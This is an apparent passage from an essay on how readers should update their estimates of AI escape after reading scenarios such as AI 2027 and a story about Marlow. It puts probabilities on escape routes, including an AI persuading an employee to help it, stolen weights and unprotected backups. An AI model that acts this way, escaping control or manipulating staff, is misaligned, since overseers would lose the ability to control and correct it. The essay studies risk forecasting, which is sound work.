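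She needs to give the other routes, including the dull ones, the same attention. She gives 1% to a thief who loses control of stolen weights, 1% to an employee whom the AI persuades to help, 0.5% to a contractor who leaves a backup on an unprotected server and 1% to everything else. The total is 3.5%, slightly more than the 3% she gave these routes before. Naming routes tends to inflate their total, so she should check it by picturing 100 possible futures and counting the escapes.

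Adding 1.4% and 3.5% gives about 5%. On these estimates, the passage justified a rise of one point, from 4% to 5%, but it moved her to 7%, two points too far. The answer depends heavily on how likely she thinks a model is to try to leave. If she put that chance at 60% instead of 20%, Marlow's route alone would contribute 4.3% and the total would be nearly 8%, so her 7% would have been slightly too low. She would therefore learn more from an hour of reading about whether models try to escape than from an hour on file sizes.

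The author could save the reader some of this work by prominently publishing his own probabilities for the outcome and for the route. *AI 2027* states doubts about its dates in its first footnote, and Kokotajlo wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he felt bad for not repeating them more often. When a commenter pointed out that he had named it AI 2027, he admitted that one colleague had told him to call it AI 2028 and another had suggested "AI Endgame". In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. That year is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects superintelligence sooner, but wants different scenarios to use different dates because the team is uncertain.

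An informed author's estimate is also evidence. Suppose Marlow's author works in AI security and puts the chance of an escape at 20%, while the reader puts it at 5%. If she trusts his judgment a quarter as much as her own, she should give his estimate a fifth of the total weight and move to 8%. She should move less if he based his estimate on the same reasons she has just considered, since she would otherwise count them twice.

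The author can tell her this in one line above the story, so that she reads it before she meets Marlow: "I think there is a 20% chance that an AI will escape in the next ten years, and a 3% chance that one will do it roughly like this."
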